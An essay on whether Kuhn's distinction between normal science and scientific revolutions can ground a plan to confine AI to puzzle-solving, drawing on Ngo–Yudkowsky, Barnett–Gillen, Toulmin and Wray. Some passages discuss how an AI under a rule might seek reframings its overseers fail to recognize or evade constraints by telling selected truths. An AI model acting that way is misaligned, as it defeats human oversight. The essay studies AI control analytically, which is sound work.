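# Whether a continuum of scientific novelty defeats plans to confine AI to normal science

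## Normal science, scientific revolutions, and the plan to keep AI to the first

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn divided the work of mature sciences into two phases. Most of the time, scientists do what he called normal science, solving puzzles inside a framework that their whole community accepts. Occasionally the community replaces its framework, wholly or in part, with an incompatible one, and this is a scientific revolution. One proposed safety measure for advanced AI, here called the confinement plan, would let AI systems solve puzzles but bar them from remaking frameworks. The main objection is that novelty in science comes in degrees, so the plan has no clear boundary to enforce.

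### Kuhn's account

"Framework" here means what Kuhn called a "paradigm", the set of concepts, model solutions, methods and standards that a research community shares. Kuhn used his term so freely that one sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two senses of it, and in a 1969 postscript he separated its main parts. Members of a research community share formulas that none of them disputes, such as f = ma; models of what the world consists of, such as a gas as tiny billiard balls in random motion; values, above all that predictions should be accurate; and model solutions, the worked problems that students learn from and later imitate. Model solutions matter most to daily work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, they suggest new puzzles and ways to attack them, and give the standard for judging an answer.

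Kuhn meant the word "puzzle" literally. Everyone who sits down to a jigsaw knows that it has a solution. It also has rules, which require the player to use all the pieces, turn the plain sides down and force nothing. A prettier picture that breaks these rules is not a solution. The problems of normal science also have rules and a solution that scientists expect to exist. Newton's theory implied that two unit masses at unit distance attract each other with the same force everywhere in the universe, but Newton could do his own work without knowing how large that force is. Finding its value, the gravitational constant, became a puzzle for others. Henry Cavendish measured it in the 1790s, about a century after Newton's *Principia*, and outstanding experimentalists have been improving the value ever since. None of them doubted that the number existed, and the difficulty lay entirely in the apparatus.

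The rules of normal science are easiest to see when a puzzle is hard to solve. For much of the eighteenth century, scientists tried and failed to derive the observed motion of the moon from Newton's laws. Some proposed changing the inverse-square law of gravity at short distances. Kuhn comments that this would have changed the framework and created a new puzzle without solving the old one. In 1750 one of the scientists found how to apply the existing law successfully, and the proposal lapsed. Unlike the proposed change, this solution stayed within normal science.

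An anomaly is a result that violates the expectations a framework creates. Scientists usually ignore anomalies or explain them away, and they are usually right to. An anomaly becomes serious when it undermines scientists' daily work, for example by casting doubt on an instrument that everyone uses. If many scientists lose confidence in the framework, the field enters a crisis and rival versions of the theory multiply. A revolution follows if a competitor displaces the old framework.

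The chemistry of burning went through all of this. Chemists in the mid-eighteenth century held that a burning body gives off a substance called phlogiston. By the early 1770s they had isolated a range of gases that the theory could not handle consistently, and they kept finding bodies that gained weight when roasted, although losing phlogiston should have made them lighter. Defenders patched the theory, for example by suggesting that phlogiston had negative weight, until there were almost as many versions of it as chemists working on gases. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated red oxide of mercury during a routine survey of the "airs" that solids release, and collected a gas. He took it for nitrous oxide, and a year later for ordinary air with less phlogiston than usual. Antoine Lavoisier worked on the same gas and by 1777 had concluded that it was a distinct substance, one of the two main constituents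 of the atmosphere, and that burning bodies take it up, but Priestley never accepted this.

Both men had oxygen in their vessels, but they no longer had a common vocabulary for it, which is the mark of a revolution. This loss of a common vocabulary is also why Kuhn denied that revolutions simply add to knowledge. Phlogiston had explained why metals resemble each other more than their ores do, and the new chemistry lost that explanation.

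The argument about AI uses two more terms. A reframing is any change to a concept, method or standard in the framework, however small. The proposal to adjust the law of gravity at short distances was an attempted reframing. A framework change is a reframing so large that old and new work no longer share concepts or standards, as when oxygen replaced phlogiston.

### The plan, premise by premise

Normal science looks like an attractive thing to hand to a powerful AI. On Kuhn's telling it does not aim at new kinds of phenomena or new theories, and its practitioners often know roughly what answer they will get before they start. Written out, the confinement plan runs:

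1. The dangerous kind of thinking is the open-ended kind that remakes frameworks.
2. An AI can do normal science without thinking of that kind.
3. Overseers can tell normal science from framework change.
4. A rule can therefore hold an AI to normal science.

This plan is a reconstruction. Nobody appears to have published it in these terms, and its parts come from people who were arguing about something else.

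The first two premises owe most to a written conversation from late 2021 between the AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky described science as a mixture of some very shallow steps, many medium ones and an occasional very deep one. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, was his example of a system that achieves a great deal without any machinery for inventing concepts. His deep steps included discarding the generalizations that had governed earlier questions and inventing new ways to represent a problem, which is close to reframing. He suspected that an AI trained until it could produce credible, ambitious new science would be past "the point of safe shallowness". Nate Soares, who moderated, identified as a crux whether "deep generality" is a good concept and whether acquiring it quickly moves AI systems from "nonscary" to "scary".

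Neither Yudkowsky nor Ngo proposed a rule against deep steps. Yudkowsky doubted that shallow work would produce something like advanced nanotechnology before people built AI that thinks deeply, whereas Ngo expected people to keep finding cleverer ways to get more work out of narrow systems. The plan shares Yudkowsky's view of the danger, but its hopes are closer to Ngo's.

AI safety researchers also use the phrase "normal science", but not always in Kuhn's sense. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 paper *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people check it. (Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their designers intend.) Some work is judged by whether a single number goes up. In "normal science", where he puts physics, biology and mathematics, experiments or proofs settle whether a result is good. In conceptual research, such as philosophy,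 people can only think hard about it. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating the checkable work, and he wants to use it to help automate the conceptual work afterwards. He therefore proposes an order for automating research, whereas the confinement plan sets a limit on it. His category could also include revolutionary theories that Kuhn's excludes, such as Einstein's relativity, because they make testable predictions.

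Battleday and Gershman (2024) draw a third division in *Artificial Intelligence for Science*. Their "easy problem" is optimizing toward a target that human scientists have specified in advance, and their "hard problem" is coming up with the problem to solve. They offered this as an account of what AI could and could not do at the time, and did not suggest that the gap made anyone safer.

Several papers on AI in science have aims that conflict with confinement. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) likens the reasoning of current AI scientists to Kuhn's normal science and treats this as a limitation to be offset by open-ended exploration and constant re-examination of prevailing theories. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) warns that AI that only speeds up normal science could produce a flood of incremental results while real shifts in framework become rarer.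 *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) goes furthest and proposes AI systems built to explore new frameworks, including programs that develop rival sciences from different starting axioms. None of this refutes the plan, but the plan would forbid what these researchers most want from AI.

One objection to premise 1 is that puzzle-solving is already dangerous enough. Using established virology to make a virus spread more easily is puzzle-solving in Kuhn's sense, since it leaves the field's framework intact. Changing a framework can also be harmless, as when a botanist overturns the classification of mosses.

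One objection to premise 2 is that ordinary research already needs conceptual invention. A LessWrong reader, replying to *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives the example of trying to find out how long neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed after release. When two measurements disagree, a scientist may blame messy biology, although the real cause is an unstated false assumption behind one of them. Finding that assumption is conceptual work, and the reader argues that normal science relies heavily on such work. If so, an AI that is good at normal science will have some of the ability the plan was meant to exclude.

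Premise 3 is the target of the continuum objection, which the heap of sand below makes precise.

Premise 4 can fail even if the first three hold, because it is easier to tell normal from revolutionary science in hindsight than in time to stop the revolutionary kind. Kuhn argued that any exact date for the discovery of oxygen between 1774 and 1777 is arbitrary, because discovering a new sort of thing means working out both that it exists and what it is, which takes time. An overseer in Priestley's laboratory would have seen a chemist collecting gases. Worse for the plan, Kuhn thought such cases typical. On his account, research within a framework is an especially effective way of bringing about that framework's replacement, because only people with precise expectations notice when something has gone wrong. A rule about what kind of work an AI does will therefore not automatically control what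 the work leads to.

### The heap and the continuum

The continuum objection has the same form as an ancient puzzle called the sorites argument, from the Greek word for heap. Ten thousand grains of sand, suitably piled, make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something that is not a heap. So 9,999 grains make a heap, and so do 9,998, and after 9,999 such steps a single grain makes a heap, which is absurd. The second premise, that one tiny step never turns a case of a thing into a non-case, is called the tolerance premise. Each instance of it seems undeniable, but together with the first premise it leads to a false conclusion.

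Now put research projects where the grains were. Line up a long series of projects, p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on to pₖ, where p₀ is a better measurement of the gravitational constant, pₖ is the replacement of phlogiston by oxygen, and each project is only very slightly more novel than the one before it. The objection then runs:

1. p₀ is normal science.
2. If any project in the series is normal science, so is the next.
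3. So pₖ, the overthrow of a framework, is normal science.

A rule that permits normal science would then permit everything. The same reasoning, applied backwards from the overthrow of phlogiston, would make even the measurement of a constant a framework change, so the rule would forbid everything. Anyone who wants to avoid both results has to draw a line somewhere in the series between two nearly identical projects.

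Some of Kuhn's own examples fall between normal and revolutionary science. Charles Coulomb's measurements of electrical force were normal science, but they still refined the theory he had used to build his apparatus. Ohm's law looks like one more formula, but it met strenuous opposition because accepting it meant redefining "current" and "resistance". The discovery of X-rays in 1895 contradicted no established theory, but it forced physicists to shield familiar equipment and repeat finished experiments, while astronomers could take it as a simple addition to knowledge. Kuhn counted the X-ray case as a small revolution, and wrote in 1969 that a revolution need not be large and may involve a community of fewer than twenty-five people. Later critics, including Stephen Toulmin and Ernan McMullin, argued that scientific change comes in many sizes.

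These cases can be ordered by novelty, but the gaps between them are fairly large. A sorites argument needs steps so small that nobody could object to any one of them, and the step from Coulomb to Ohm is clearly larger than that. The objector has to claim that other projects, actual or possible, fill the gaps. This is plausible, but it is an additional claim about science that the analogy with a heap does not support.

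The objection also has a version that unfolds over time, which bears more on premise 4 than on premise 3. Here the series is one research program, and each p is its state after one more permitted reframing. An AI adjusts a definition, then a method, then the standard for a good measurement. No single adjustment breaks the rule, but by the end the work no longer shares concepts with the framework it started from. The relevant quantity is cumulative drift, the total distance the work has moved from its starting framework, and a rule that checks one step at a time does not measure it.

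The heap argument is clearly flawed, since heaps exist and single grains are not heaps, though philosophers disagree about where the flaw lies. The same reasoning would erase the distinctions between tall and short people and between day and night, which people manage to use. So showing that science forms a continuum does not by itself show that the confinement plan fails. The plan could also fail despite having a good line, if the harm comes from permitted work. Whether it succeeds depends on whether there is a line between puzzle-solving and framework change that an overseer could actually use, and whether the danger lies on the framework-change side.

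## Why puzzle-solving might be safer than changing the framework

The case for confining AI to normal science rests on the idea that normal science needs little consequentialist planning and changing the framework needs a lot. Consequentialist planning means choosing actions by searching for those that bring about a chosen outcome in the world. An AI that plans this way toward the wrong outcome has a reason to get around anyone who might stop it, because being stopped would prevent the outcome. A program that only matches patterns has no such reason.

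Kuhn's account gives some grounds for expecting puzzle-solving to be safer. An AI could learn a field's puzzles by imitating the model solutions, and trainers could use the framework's standard to tell the AI when it had an answer right. Anyone replacing the framework has much less guidance, because they have to decide which questions are worth asking while the standard for a good answer is in dispute. An AI that could do this in chemistry might also do it in other areas.

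### Shallow and deep steps

The fullest discussion of this idea is a conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky from late 2021, published in February 2022. Yudkowsky argued that science is built from shallow, medium and deep steps and needs all three. An AI that could take only shallow steps would therefore produce almost no science, however many it took. He thought this was true of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He compared it to "publication factories", where well-schooled people rearrange scientific sentences into plausible papers that never add up to progress.

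Ngo asked Yudkowsky to suppose that a later model could hold its own in a debate with a professor of economics. Yudkowsky asked whether it would use arguments it had read or good ones that no economist had made. If it used arguments it had read, he said, it could win the debate and still be unable to do science. Ngo thought that requiring good new arguments set a very high standard, since most professors may never have met it.

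The deep steps that Yudkowsky listed included rethinking old generalizations and representations, working out which questions to ask, and making plans to answer them. The system would have to do all this in unfamiliar domains, where developers could not feasibly simulate a billion training examples. AlphaFold did none of this, and he said it lacked the machinery to invent new concepts or to do anything with them.

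He then asked why a system with the deep abilities would not also notice that the world contains humans, and notice itself. This is the main support for premise 1, that the dangerous kind of thinking is the kind that remakes frameworks. His description of the deep steps doesn't tie them to any subject, so a system that can find a better way to represent a problem in chemistry can probably also find a better way to represent the problem of its overseers. But a system could notice its overseers without wanting to get around them, and his question doesn't address why it would want to.

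Yudkowsky's deep steps also differ from Kuhn's framework changes. A step is deep because of what the thinker has to do, whereas a framework change happens to a community. (The researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen is also concerned with novelty within a mind.) Yudkowsky's example of work that needs deep steps was advanced nanotechnology, which he expected to require abstract concepts that nobody has yet thought of, though perhaps of a familiar type. Such work could leave the accepted frameworks of physics and chemistry in place, but the plan depends on deep steps and framework changes coinciding.

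Ngo doubted that useful engineering needs so much depth. He said that a car has thousands of parts that each do something specific, and that the deep principles of engines were not crucial to building early ones. Yudkowsky replied that steam engines did not work until people had the mathematics of heat. Ngo accepted this, perhaps too quickly, since Thomas Newcomen's steam engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712, about half a century before Joseph Black worked out latent heat. The example gives some support to premise 2, that an AI can do normal science without the dangerous kind of thinking.

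Ngo's better argument for premise 2 was that shallow systems, meaning AI without general intelligence, would probably become good at research. He expected them to become better at it than a person of low ability. That person and Einstein are very similar compared with other minds, so it would be an odd coincidence if the systems' limit fell in the narrow gap between them. Yudkowsky replied that the limit is below the person of low ability, which Ngo called a strong prediction.

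Ngo also questioned whether shallow and deep are separate kinds. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a September 2021 document with Yudkowsky's comments, he described a continuous spectrum from memorizing patterns to general intelligence. He argued that to memorize more patterns, a system has to start understanding them abstractly and inferring some parts from others, and so gradually builds a model of the world. He doubted that humans had gone through a sharp change in their basic way of thinking, because human and chimpanzee brains are so similar and the two lines separated recently. Yudkowsky agreed that there could be a spectrum, but said it did not follow that systems like GPT-3 could move all the way along it.

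Ngo meant this as a reason to expect gradual progress. It is also a problem for the confinement plan, because premise 1 then has a continuum of its own. Even if overseers could classify every research project correctly, there might be no point at which an AI's thinking changed from safe to dangerous.

### Two models of discovery

Near the end of the exchange, Ngo described two models of how discovery works. In the first, discovery takes effort, and the discoverer has to be very goal-directed in choosing and testing hypotheses. In the second, discovery depends on flashes of insight, which come from pattern-matching that has little connection to the insights' effects on the world.

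Only the second model lets an AI make discoveries without consequentialist planning. In the first, the discoverer chooses each experiment for what it will contribute to a result. Choosing actions for their expected effects is consequentialist planning, even when the result is only knowledge. In the second, the AI takes in data and outputs a suggestion. It does not have to represent the future or prefer one future to another, and the people who asked can supply the goals.

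Yudkowsky said that the first model was true and the second false. He argued that people think insight is disconnected from goals because they cannot see the machinery. Someone who has never looked inside a watch might think that the second hand and the minute hand move independently, but they share a battery and a timing mechanism. "The flashes of insight come to people who were looking in nonrandom places," he said. Even if they were following intuition instead of a plan, past success and failure had trained that intuition. Similarly, he said, nobody plans how to walk, but everyone who walks learned by falling over as a baby and is descended from ancestors who fell over less.

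This is a good reply to the idea that insight comes from nowhere. Yudkowsky showed that results shape intuition, but that does not settle whether a mind with well-shaped intuitions must also search for ways to bring results about, which is what matters for the plan. Walking suggests that it need not. People learned to walk by falling over, but the reflexes that keep them upright work without searching for ways to do so.

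Ngo answered that the first model probably fitted human scientists better, but he was unsure how far this was because evolution has done so little to adapt humans to science. He compared this with physical activity, to which evolution has adapted humans a great deal. There, a coach decides what to practice, but nearly all the work is the player's practice, which updates the player's intuitions. An AI with enough practice at science might be more like the player. In normal science, the framework supplies the puzzles and the standard for solving them, which is part of the coach's job, and humans could do the rest.

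Yudkowsky had already considered something like this player. His one qualm about his own position was that current techniques could produce more shallow thinking than ever before. He was fairly sure that GPT-4 would not produce sound science papers, and mostly sure about GPT-5, which he imagined as GPT-3 with more layers and more training. He was less sure about what people might do with shallow systems in five years. If such a system did write good papers, he suspected that it would have "shallowly learned stuff that adds up to deep stuff". He also considered a system that remained shallow but made up for it with speed, thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, and said, "I cannot absolutely rule it out".

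He could imagine being surprised in this way but did not expect it. He compared it to guessing in 2014 whether Go or self-driving cars would produce the next big surprise. Hardly anyone then would have guessed that Go needed shallower thinking than driving.

The confinement plan depends on the outcome that Yudkowsky thought unlikely. If shallow lessons add up to deep ability, as grains add up to a heap in the heap argument, then trainers who drill an AI on puzzles until it is very good at them will also have built the ability they meant to leave out. Good papers would not show whether this had happened, because a fast shallow system and a deep one would both produce them. Yudkowsky's five years are now up, and evidence from the AI systems built since, discussed below, bears on the question more directly than anything either man could cite in 2021.

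### Novelty, difficulty or length

In 2024 Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, published a more systematic argument for Ngo's first model. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, consider science on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

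1. Nobody knows in advance the steps that will lead to success, so people can specify the task only by its outcome.
2. On the way, the AI will meet many kinds of obstacles that nobody foresaw.
3. It cannot have stored a response to every obstacle, so it has to work out responses as obstacles appear.
4. To tell good responses from bad ones, it needs some way of recognizing what leads to the outcome.
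5. An AI that reliably succeeds will therefore behave approximately as though it chooses its actions to bring the outcome about.

Step 3 is plausible because working out the next experiment after seeing the last result takes far less work than planning for every possible result in advance. A project of thirty experiments in sequence, each with three possible results, has 3³⁰ possible sequences of results, about 200 trillion, and a plan written in advance would need a branch for each.

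Barnett and Gillen also define an outcome goal mathematically. Let a be the AI's early actions, s the state of the world over some later period, and g whether the AI achieved its goal. The goal is consequentialist if MI(a; g | s) ≤ ε, where ε is a small number and MI is mutual information, a measure of how much you learn about one thing by learning another. Once you know how things turned out, you learn almost nothing more about whether the AI succeeded by also learning what it did. "Cure this cancer" is roughly such a goal. With a constraint, once you know the early actions and states, you learn almost nothing more from later events about whether the AI obeyed.

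A rule of "normal science only", applied to each step as the AI takes it, is a constraint in this sense. Barnett and Gillen accept that a capable AI can have constraints, but they expect simple ones to fail when the AI searches for ways to reach the outcome. Their example is a ban on false statements, which an AI can get around by telling only selected truths. Similarly, an AI that was pursuing a cure and was not allowed to reframe anything would have reason to look for reframings that its overseers did not recognize.

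If the argument is right, doing hard science makes an AI dangerous, but the plan works only if the danger comes specifically from changing the framework. Barnett and Gillen use "novel" for whatever an AI's original training did not teach it to do. Their scale goes from copying training data, through Go strategies that nobody has seen, to inventing special relativity from scratch. A new Go strategy is novel in this sense but doesn't change the rules of Go. Their examples of hard tasks include the development of quantum mechanics, which did replace a framework, but also the Human Genome Project and the Apollo program, which were puzzle-solving on an enormous scale. The Manhattan Project's scientists had to invent Monte Carlo methods, a way of doing difficult integrals by random sampling, but this didn't change the framework of nuclear physics.

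Barnett and Gillen mention easy, useful work that a safe AI could do, such as writing fairly simple code. But they say an AI limited to such work could not speed up research dramatically, partly because it could not invent "conceptual frames for specific problems". If they are right, even ambitious normal science needs a lot of reframing, which counts against premise 2.

Difficulty does not quite fit either. Commenting on Ngo's document, Yudkowsky said he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before the world ended. He was not fine with an AI designing nanomachinery, which he called a different order of problem. He said only the nanomachinery offered a route to decisive impact on the world. Both men expected mathematics to be shallower than science, an expectation tested below against evidence from later AI systems.

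A reader called Simon made a similar point in the comments on *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe*, the LessWrong version of the report. A chess program chooses strong moves without trying to affect anything outside the game, and Simon argued that trainers could likewise reward an AI for good scientific output without rewarding it for what the output does in the world. He considered an AI directly dangerous if it chooses outputs based on the effects they will have. The reply from the report's side accepted this definition and agreed that formal proof search can be safe in this way. It denied that the same is true of designing a fusion rocket, because a good design is one that works when somebody builds it, which is a fact about the future. Simon thought an AI could judge designs in a simulated world instead of the real one.

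The length of a task also matters, because the number of possible histories grows with each experiment. But a program that runs the same analysis on a million samples has a long task and doesn't need to plan. A long task requires planning when it involves a series of obstacles that need different responses. Ngo put most of his probability of catastrophe on AI trained mainly through open-ended trial and error rather than limited tasks. Commenting on Ngo's list of ways to train AI, Yudkowsky attributed all the benefit to the tasks being bounded and little or none to human feedback.

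The following cases show how far these properties come apart. The entries are judgments, and some are debatable.

| Task | Replaces a framework? | Long, with varied obstacles? | Success depends on events in the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | No | Yes | Yes |
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | No | Yes | No |
| Developing quantum mechanics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proposing, in one answer, to redefine a basic quantity using published data | Yes, if the field accepts it | No | Barely |

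The confinement plan would allow the first task and forbid the last, but the argument from obstacles gives much more reason to worry about the first. Defenders of the plan can reply that novelty and obstacles usually go together, because model solutions tell scientists what kind of trouble to expect, and scientists lose that guidance when a framework fails. This is probably true on average, which makes framework change a warning sign for the dangerous kind of thinking. But a rule against framework change will miss an AI that plans its way through a ten-year project in orthodox biology.

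One can also resist the argument without Kuhn's distinction. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and argues that people do not need to build AI with long-term consequentialist motivations that would be safe to optimize extremely hard. The essay presents less cause for worry than the book, especially about AI of intermediate capability, which it treats as the most important kind for making later systems safe. If that is right, developers could limit how far ahead an AI's goals reach, and that limit would apply equally to an AI measuring the gravitational constant and to one proposing a new theory of gravity.

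## The evidence that novelty in science is a matter of degree

The heap argument assumed that someone could line up research projects with only tiny differences in novelty between neighbors. Premise 3 of the confinement plan, that overseers can tell normal science from framework change, depends on whether real science is like that, which is a historical question.

Historians before Kuhn had mostly kept the word "revolution" for rare upheavals with consequences far outside one science. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change*, Kuhn extended it to changes of theory that mattered only inside a single discipline. His broader use let critics ask how small a change could be and still count as a revolution.

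### Toulmin and the shrinking catastrophes

At a London colloquium in 1965, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued to Kuhn that novelty in science is a matter of degree, using the analogy of a dispute about rocks and fossils that ran from about 1825 to 1860. *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970) includes both his paper and Kuhn's reply.

According to Toulmin, Georges Cuvier attributed sharp breaks in the fossil record to catastrophes, events too sudden and violent for ordinary physical and chemical processes to explain. His opponents, the uniformitarians, held that the same processes had always acted in the same way. Then each side moved toward the other. Charles Darwin found that recent earthquakes in Chile had shifted layers of rock by as much as 20 feet in one tremor, which persuaded the uniformitarian Charles Lyell that past earthquakes might have been worse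 than he had supposed. Meanwhile Louis Agassiz, who had taken up Cuvier's theory, found that the evidence required more and more catastrophes, each smaller. Eventually there were so many small ones that they showed regularities of their own, and it was no longer plausible that they lay beyond natural explanation. Toulmin thought Agassiz's seemingly harmless change had destroyed the test that separated catastrophes from ordinary geology.

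Toulmin thought Kuhn had made the same move. He read Kuhn's early work as describing total breaks that came perhaps once in two hundred years in a given science and left the two sides unable to understand each other. But many physicists worked from 1890 to 1930, right through the change from Newton to Einstein, and could explain afterwards what reasons had changed their minds. By 1965, as Toulmin saw it, Kuhn was writing about conceptual mismatches so small that every new generation of scientists might have some with the last. Toulmin called these "micro-revolutions". His argument runs:

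1. What marked a revolution off from normal science was that the break was absolute.
2. No conceptual change in science is absolute.
3. So nothing marks revolutions off, and there are only larger and smaller conceptual changes.

In place of Kuhn's two phases, Toulmin proposed an evolutionary model. Scientists suggest many variants of the theories their field accepts, and the few that survive become the next generation's starting point. A micro-revolution is one such variant. Historians can ask separately why scientists proposed these variants and why the community kept a particular one, and Toulmin expected the answers to differ. The number of variants depends a good deal on how much opportunity society gives people to do original work, while the profession mostly sets its own standards for choosing among them. Those standards also change, but more slowly than the theories scientists use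 them to judge.

If Toulmin is right, framework changes are not a separate class of events that a rule could forbid. An AI's proposals would be additional variants, some bolder than others, and how the scientific community chooses among them would matter more than how bold any one proposal is.

Kuhn denied that he had retreated from his original position. His 1962 book already counted the discoveries of X-rays and of the planet Uranus as revolutions, and he had only ever claimed that communication across a revolution was partial. He also interpreted the geological debate differently. In his account, the uniformitarians were right that catastrophes had natural causes, but they lost the argument over whether sudden, violent events had shaped the earth alongside slow erosion. "Even today we do not treat tidal waves as special cases of erosion," he wrote.

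This is a good answer to step 1. A slight earthquake is still an earthquake, so catastrophes can be small and common and still differ in kind from erosion. Kuhn needed a test other than size, and his was whether a change adds to a community's shared beliefs or makes the community rebuild some of them. His best examples are pairs that look about equally important. Ohm's law and the Joule-Lenz law, which gives the heat that a current produces in a wire, are both one-line formulas about current and resistance. But Ohm's law made physicists redefine those terms, while the Joule-Lenz law used concepts they already had, and nobody fought it in the same way. Likewise, the discovery of oxygen came with a new theory of burning, whereas neon fitted into a column of the periodic table that helium had already opened.

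Toulmin could still ask which beliefs a change has to disturb. Kuhn could answer that small revisions alter particular puzzle solutions and leave the framework intact, but that answer requires a clear line between the framework and the rest of a science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Kuhn, he arguably never drew that line in any detail.

Kuhn admitted that his test for whether a development was normal or revolutionary was hard to apply. When people asked him about particular cases, he usually had to answer that he did not know. To find out, a historian has to learn what the relevant group was committed to before and after the change, and often how its members reacted when someone first proposed it. The answer also depends on the group. Oxygen was a revolution for chemists, but for most mathematical astronomers it was just another gas. Kuhn thought that once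 historians had identified the right groups, typically of a hundred people or fewer, they could answer the question as precisely as his distinction required. Someone overseeing an AI may need a much more precise answer, and may need it sooner.

Kuhn's defense also creates a problem for the confinement plan. If small revolutions differ in kind from puzzle-solving, a rule could forbid all revolutions, but on Kuhn's account small ones happen regularly in very small groups, so the rule would stop a lot of ordinary research. A rule that forbids only the revolutions big enough to worry about needs a threshold of size, and everyone in this dispute agrees that revolutions come in many sizes.

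### Depth and difficulty

In *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*, McMullin sorted Kuhn's own examples by how much each one changed science. He called the discovery of X-rays a shallow revolution because it changed laboratory practice but hardly affected theory or the textbooks. The replacement of phlogiston by oxygen was an intermediate revolution because it gave chemistry new concepts and new problems, but Priestley and Lavoisier still judged theories by the same sorts of criteria, perhaps with different weights.

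The Copernican revolution took about a century and a half, from Copernicus's book of 1543 to Newton's *Principia*. It was deep because it changed what counted as evidence. Galileo's followers relied on idealization, measurement and mathematics in ways that Aristotelians thought illegitimate, so the two sides disagreed even about how to settle their dispute. McMullin suspected that science might have needed only one revolution this deep. Quantum mechanics came close, since Bohr and Einstein differed over what counted as good science.

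Three depths do not by themselves make a continuum, since each corresponds to a different part of the framework: laboratory procedure, theory, and the standards for judging theories. In the philosopher Larry Laudan's step-by-step model, discussed below, such parts need not change together. An overseer could use these differences to limit an AI, for example by letting it revise procedures but not standards.

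McMullin made a separate claim about degrees, which concerns how hard disagreements are to settle. He doubted that there is a sharp contrast between puzzles, which have an agreed test of a solution, and debates between frameworks. He pointed out that scientists often choose between rival theories when no framework is at stake. When he wrote, paleontologists were bitterly divided over what had caused the end-Cretaceous extinctions, and planetary physicists over how the moon had formed. He suspected that history contains "a spectrum of different levels of intractability" and no sharp division.

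The examples are good evidence that a dispute can be stubborn without being revolutionary, but weaker evidence for a continuum, because McMullin did not rank the disputes or offer a way to measure them. Later researchers have tried to measure novelty from citations, and their results matter for whether anyone could set a limit on it.

### The double helix

Another difficulty for Kuhn is that a discovery can be enormously important without disturbing a framework. Politi's *Scientific Revolutions, Specialization and the Discovery of the Structure of DNA* quotes Alexander Bird's example, from 2000, of the double helix. The structure was unexpected, but it contradicted nothing that biologists expected. Bird argued that the discovery did not arise from a crisis and required "little or no revision of existing paradigms", yet opened major new fields. The structure immediately suggested how cells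 copy genetic information.

Two defenders of Kuhn have answered Bird. Wray (2007), in *Kuhnian revolutions revisited*, agrees with Bird that the discovery was neither normal nor revolutionary. He places it among discoveries that give a field its first framework, a category Kuhn's account already contains. Politi calls the creation of molecular biology a revolution, but only for the scientists who took part. They came from crystallography, chemistry and information theory as well as genetics, and they had to develop new concepts and methods together. Something like a crisis had also preceded their work. In 1936 the geneticist Hermann Muller wrote that geneticists were helpless to analyze the gene any further, and called for physicists and chemists to step in.

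Politi's history of the new field is persuasive, but most of Bird's point still holds, because Politi agrees that the double helix was not revolutionary in itself. Three philosophers with half a century of hindsight therefore classify the same discovery in three different ways. Someone overseeing an AI in 1953 would have had to classify it with much less information. They would probably have seen two people fitting a model of one molecule to other people's data, and let the work proceed. That work led to genetic engineering, so a rule against framework change would not have prevented one of the most powerful technologies of the century.

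### Wray's three conditions

Wray concedes that Kuhn's examples are a mixed lot. He denies that normal and revolutionary science differ only in degree, and gives three conditions for a revolution:

1. A research community reorganizes its taxonomy, the scheme by which it sorts things into kinds.
2. Its members are widely disappointed with existing practices.
3. They cannot settle the dispute by appealing to standards they share.

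Each condition is necessary, and the three together are sufficient.

The first comes from Kuhn's later work, and Wray illustrates it with the word "planet". For followers of Ptolemy, a planet was a star that wandered against the background of the others. The sun and the moon were therefore planets and the earth was not. For Copernicus, a planet was a body that circles the sun. The earth became a planet, the sun stopped being one, and the moon went into a new category, the satellites of planets. The two lists of planets are:

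- **Ptolemy:** Moon, Mercury, Venus, Sun, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn
- **Copernicus:** Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn

The Ptolemaic and Copernican lists of planets share five members, and neither list contains the other. Kuhn came to think that a scientific taxonomy cannot hold two kinds that overlap like this, so astronomers could not keep both senses of "planet". The discovery of Uranus only added a planet to the Copernican list. Wray therefore removes the discoveries of Uranus and X-rays from Kuhn's list of revolutions.

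The third condition is his answer to McMullin. Problems may be more or less intractable, but people agree on how to judge a solution in normal science and do not in a revolution. Early modern astronomers shared the standard of accurate prediction, but it could not decide between Ptolemy's theory and Copernicus's. Tables based on Ptolemy sometimes put Mars as much as 5 degrees from its true position, and in 1625 the Copernican error was still nearly 5 degrees. So people chose on other grounds. Copernicans could explain why Mercury and Venus never stray far from the sun, which Ptolemy's followers had stipulated. The Ptolemaic theory fitted the physics of the day, a literal reading of Scripture, and the failure to detect stellar parallax, the small yearly shift in the stars' positions that a moving earth should produce. Astronomers had no agreed way to weigh these advantages against each other.

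Wray also insists that only communities have revolutions. Tycho Brahe gave up Ptolemy's theory for one of his own, but astronomy had its revolution only when a much-altered Copernican scheme became generally accepted. Historians who look closely at the period find it hard to locate a sharp break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009) reports that they find all the supposed revolutionaries still worked partly within older traditions. Wray attributes the difficulty to scale and thinks the revolution is plain to anyone who compares the whole community before and after.

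Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomy differ in kind, since the earth counts as a planet in only one of them. But astronomers accepted the Copernican system one at a time over many decades, so there was no clear moment when the old astronomy gave way to the new. Kuhn later compared revolutions to the origin of new species, which biologists can recognize only some time afterwards and can never date exactly.

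### Could an overseer use the conditions?

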